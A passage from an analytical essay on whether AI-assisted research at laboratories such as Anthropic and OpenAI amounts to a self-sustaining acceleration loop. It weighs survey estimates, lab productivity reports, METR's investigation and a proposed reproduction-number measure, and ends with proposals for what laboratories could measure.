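| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 1.13 | keeps accelerating |
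| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 | keeps accelerating |

The survey figure is more likely to be wrong in the direction of the second and third rows. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and they note that making staff faster doesn't speed up the rest of research as much. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which isn't the model whose score they use.

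The paper's figure of a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms comes from a published estimate that covers both pretraining and post-training, but it fits poorly with the paper's other numbers. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, which together with tenfold better algorithms should have raised the index by about 25 points a year. With threefold better algorithms, the index should have risen by about 17 points a year, much closer to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI observed.

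A late gain is harder to dismiss. An average over 16 points is weak evidence about the most recent point, and AI that can only complete a line of code helps research much less than AI that can run an experiment. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising. In a separate note, METR's Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

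The paper also allows a second estimate. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation at run time imply that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. If companies spend their research money efficiently, AI workers add to research effort in proportion to their share of the spending. For the loop to sustain itself, that share would have to be about half of all research spending if a point is worth 30%, while at 15% the entire budget would not quite be enough.

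No laboratory has published the share of its research computing that it uses to run coding models internally. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### What the laboratories report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe this category as work that AI completes on its own, with only high-level human supervision, and put the share in March at 1%. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, so the result would be too high if those models overrate AI's contribution.

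Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks in the same chart but completes none of them fully autonomously. A share of tasks also does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The share can even rise without saving anyone time, for example if teams let Claude run many minor experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

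Anthropic estimated that its overall pace had less than doubled. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the share of real research tasks that its models complete without human help. Naam reports that the models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was similar to the average for the period. He takes this as a sign that AI is far from doing research alone, which would require combining many tasks that take people weeks or months. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts the current loop gain at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the third row of the table.

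OpenAI's data support the claim about autonomy better than the claim about the loop. If a model finishes a four-hour task after a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, the task does not count as an unaided success, but the researcher has still saved almost four hours. The loop gain depends on how much AI speeds up research, which can increase even when the rate of unaided success does not.

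Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers used AI much more. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about 150 dollars in June and 600 dollars in late August. He guesses that the final jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, Naam's figures up to July would not include its effect, although the later data in his November article still showed slow growth. Spending is an input, so it shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much more they discover.

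### More activity than output

AI can raise software developers' activity much more than their output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity as before.

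This is a reason to discount figures such as Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If code turned into results at the same rate as in the study, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as many results. AI research may convert code into results better or worse than ordinary software development, but a laboratory that measures only code will probably overestimate its loop gain.

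*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR experiment that compares spending with results more directly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human work fell much more slowly, and each additional 1% of speed cost an estimated 2,500 dollars of labour. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Still, it suggests that running today's agents for longer produces something closer to the copier's one-off gain than to compounding.

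Imas and Garicano, the economists whose analysis Naam cites, draw a similar conclusion from studying whole companies. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome this because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. He argues that models in mathematics went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years by working persistently on many approachable problems. The NanoGPT result fits part of his argument, since agents found the easy improvements quickly. Whether the next model finds new easy improvements matters more for the loop than how soon the current model runs out of them.

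### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress nearly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

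A doubled pace can occur whether or not the loop sustains itself. If AI caused the whole speed-up to 1.9 times, a constant loop gain of 0.47 would be enough to maintain it. With a loop gain above 1, the pace would also reach 1.9 times on its way to something much faster. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, the pace levels off in the first case and keeps rising in the second.

The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 times mostly don't reflect such a rise, because they aren't comparable. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models.

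Staff reported a steeper increase. According to The Indian Express, those using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, doubling research effort puts the loop above the threshold if the new model scores less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers these self-ratings very weak evidence, because they came from informal Slack polls and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

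METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind several times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

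In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi recounts that after the report, several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expected advanced AI sooner. These revisions are not additional evidence about the loop, because they respond to the same partly redacted report.

### Telling amplification from fast progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes measuring the loop with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists count how many people each patient infects:

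reproduction number = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. The hardening rate σ is how much harder further progress becomes with the same gain. Suppose one step could make research 20% more productive, half of that benefit survives, and the next step is 8% harder. The reproduction number is then 10/8, or 1.25, and improvements amplify. If slow reviews let only 30% of the benefit through, the reproduction number falls to 0.75. It is the same quantity as the loop gain when both are calculated from the same measure of progress.

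The formula leaves out spending, staff and the number of computers. In Burtsev's basic model, increasing these speeds everything up but does not change the reproduction number. A rich company can therefore progress rapidly without any self-amplification.

Conversely, a loop just above the threshold could easily pass for ordinary progress for years, because improvements take time to return as better research tools. However much a company spends, an extra gain can be multiplied by the reproduction number at most once per development cycle. With six-month cycles, the gain would take at least seven years to double at a reproduction number of 1.05, and about a year and a half at 1.25.

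Complete data from Anthropic may still miss part of the loop, because one company's improvements can lead to improvements at another through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined reproduction number would be 1.1.

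Amplification need not last, either. In Burtsev's illustration, progress gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current approach. If the benefit to research stays the same, a reproduction number that starts at 2 falls to 1 halfway to the limit and approaches zero near it. A new approach could move the limit. These scenarios are not forecasts, since nobody has yet measured χ, a or σ for a real laboratory.

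### What laboratories could measure

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers. These figures would help to estimate r and would supply the share missing from the second calculation above. To detect the start of an acceleration, the researchers ask for the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also want information on bottlenecks and on how companies supervise their internal systems. McCandlish's objection applies only weakly to most of these figures, because a company can publish its spending shares without revealing which ideas worked.

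Some of the measurements would be easy to make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who make such choices every week. They would indicate whether a shortage of computing power is likely to hold automated research back.

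The most informative proposal is a randomised trial of how much additional AI capability raises research productivity. It would turn the question about Intel's engineers into a real experiment. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one for a few weeks, and compare their research results instead of their lines of code. If the models were 8 index points apart and Cunningham and colleagues' other values held, the loop would sustain itself only if the teams with the newer model got about 3.4 times as much research done.
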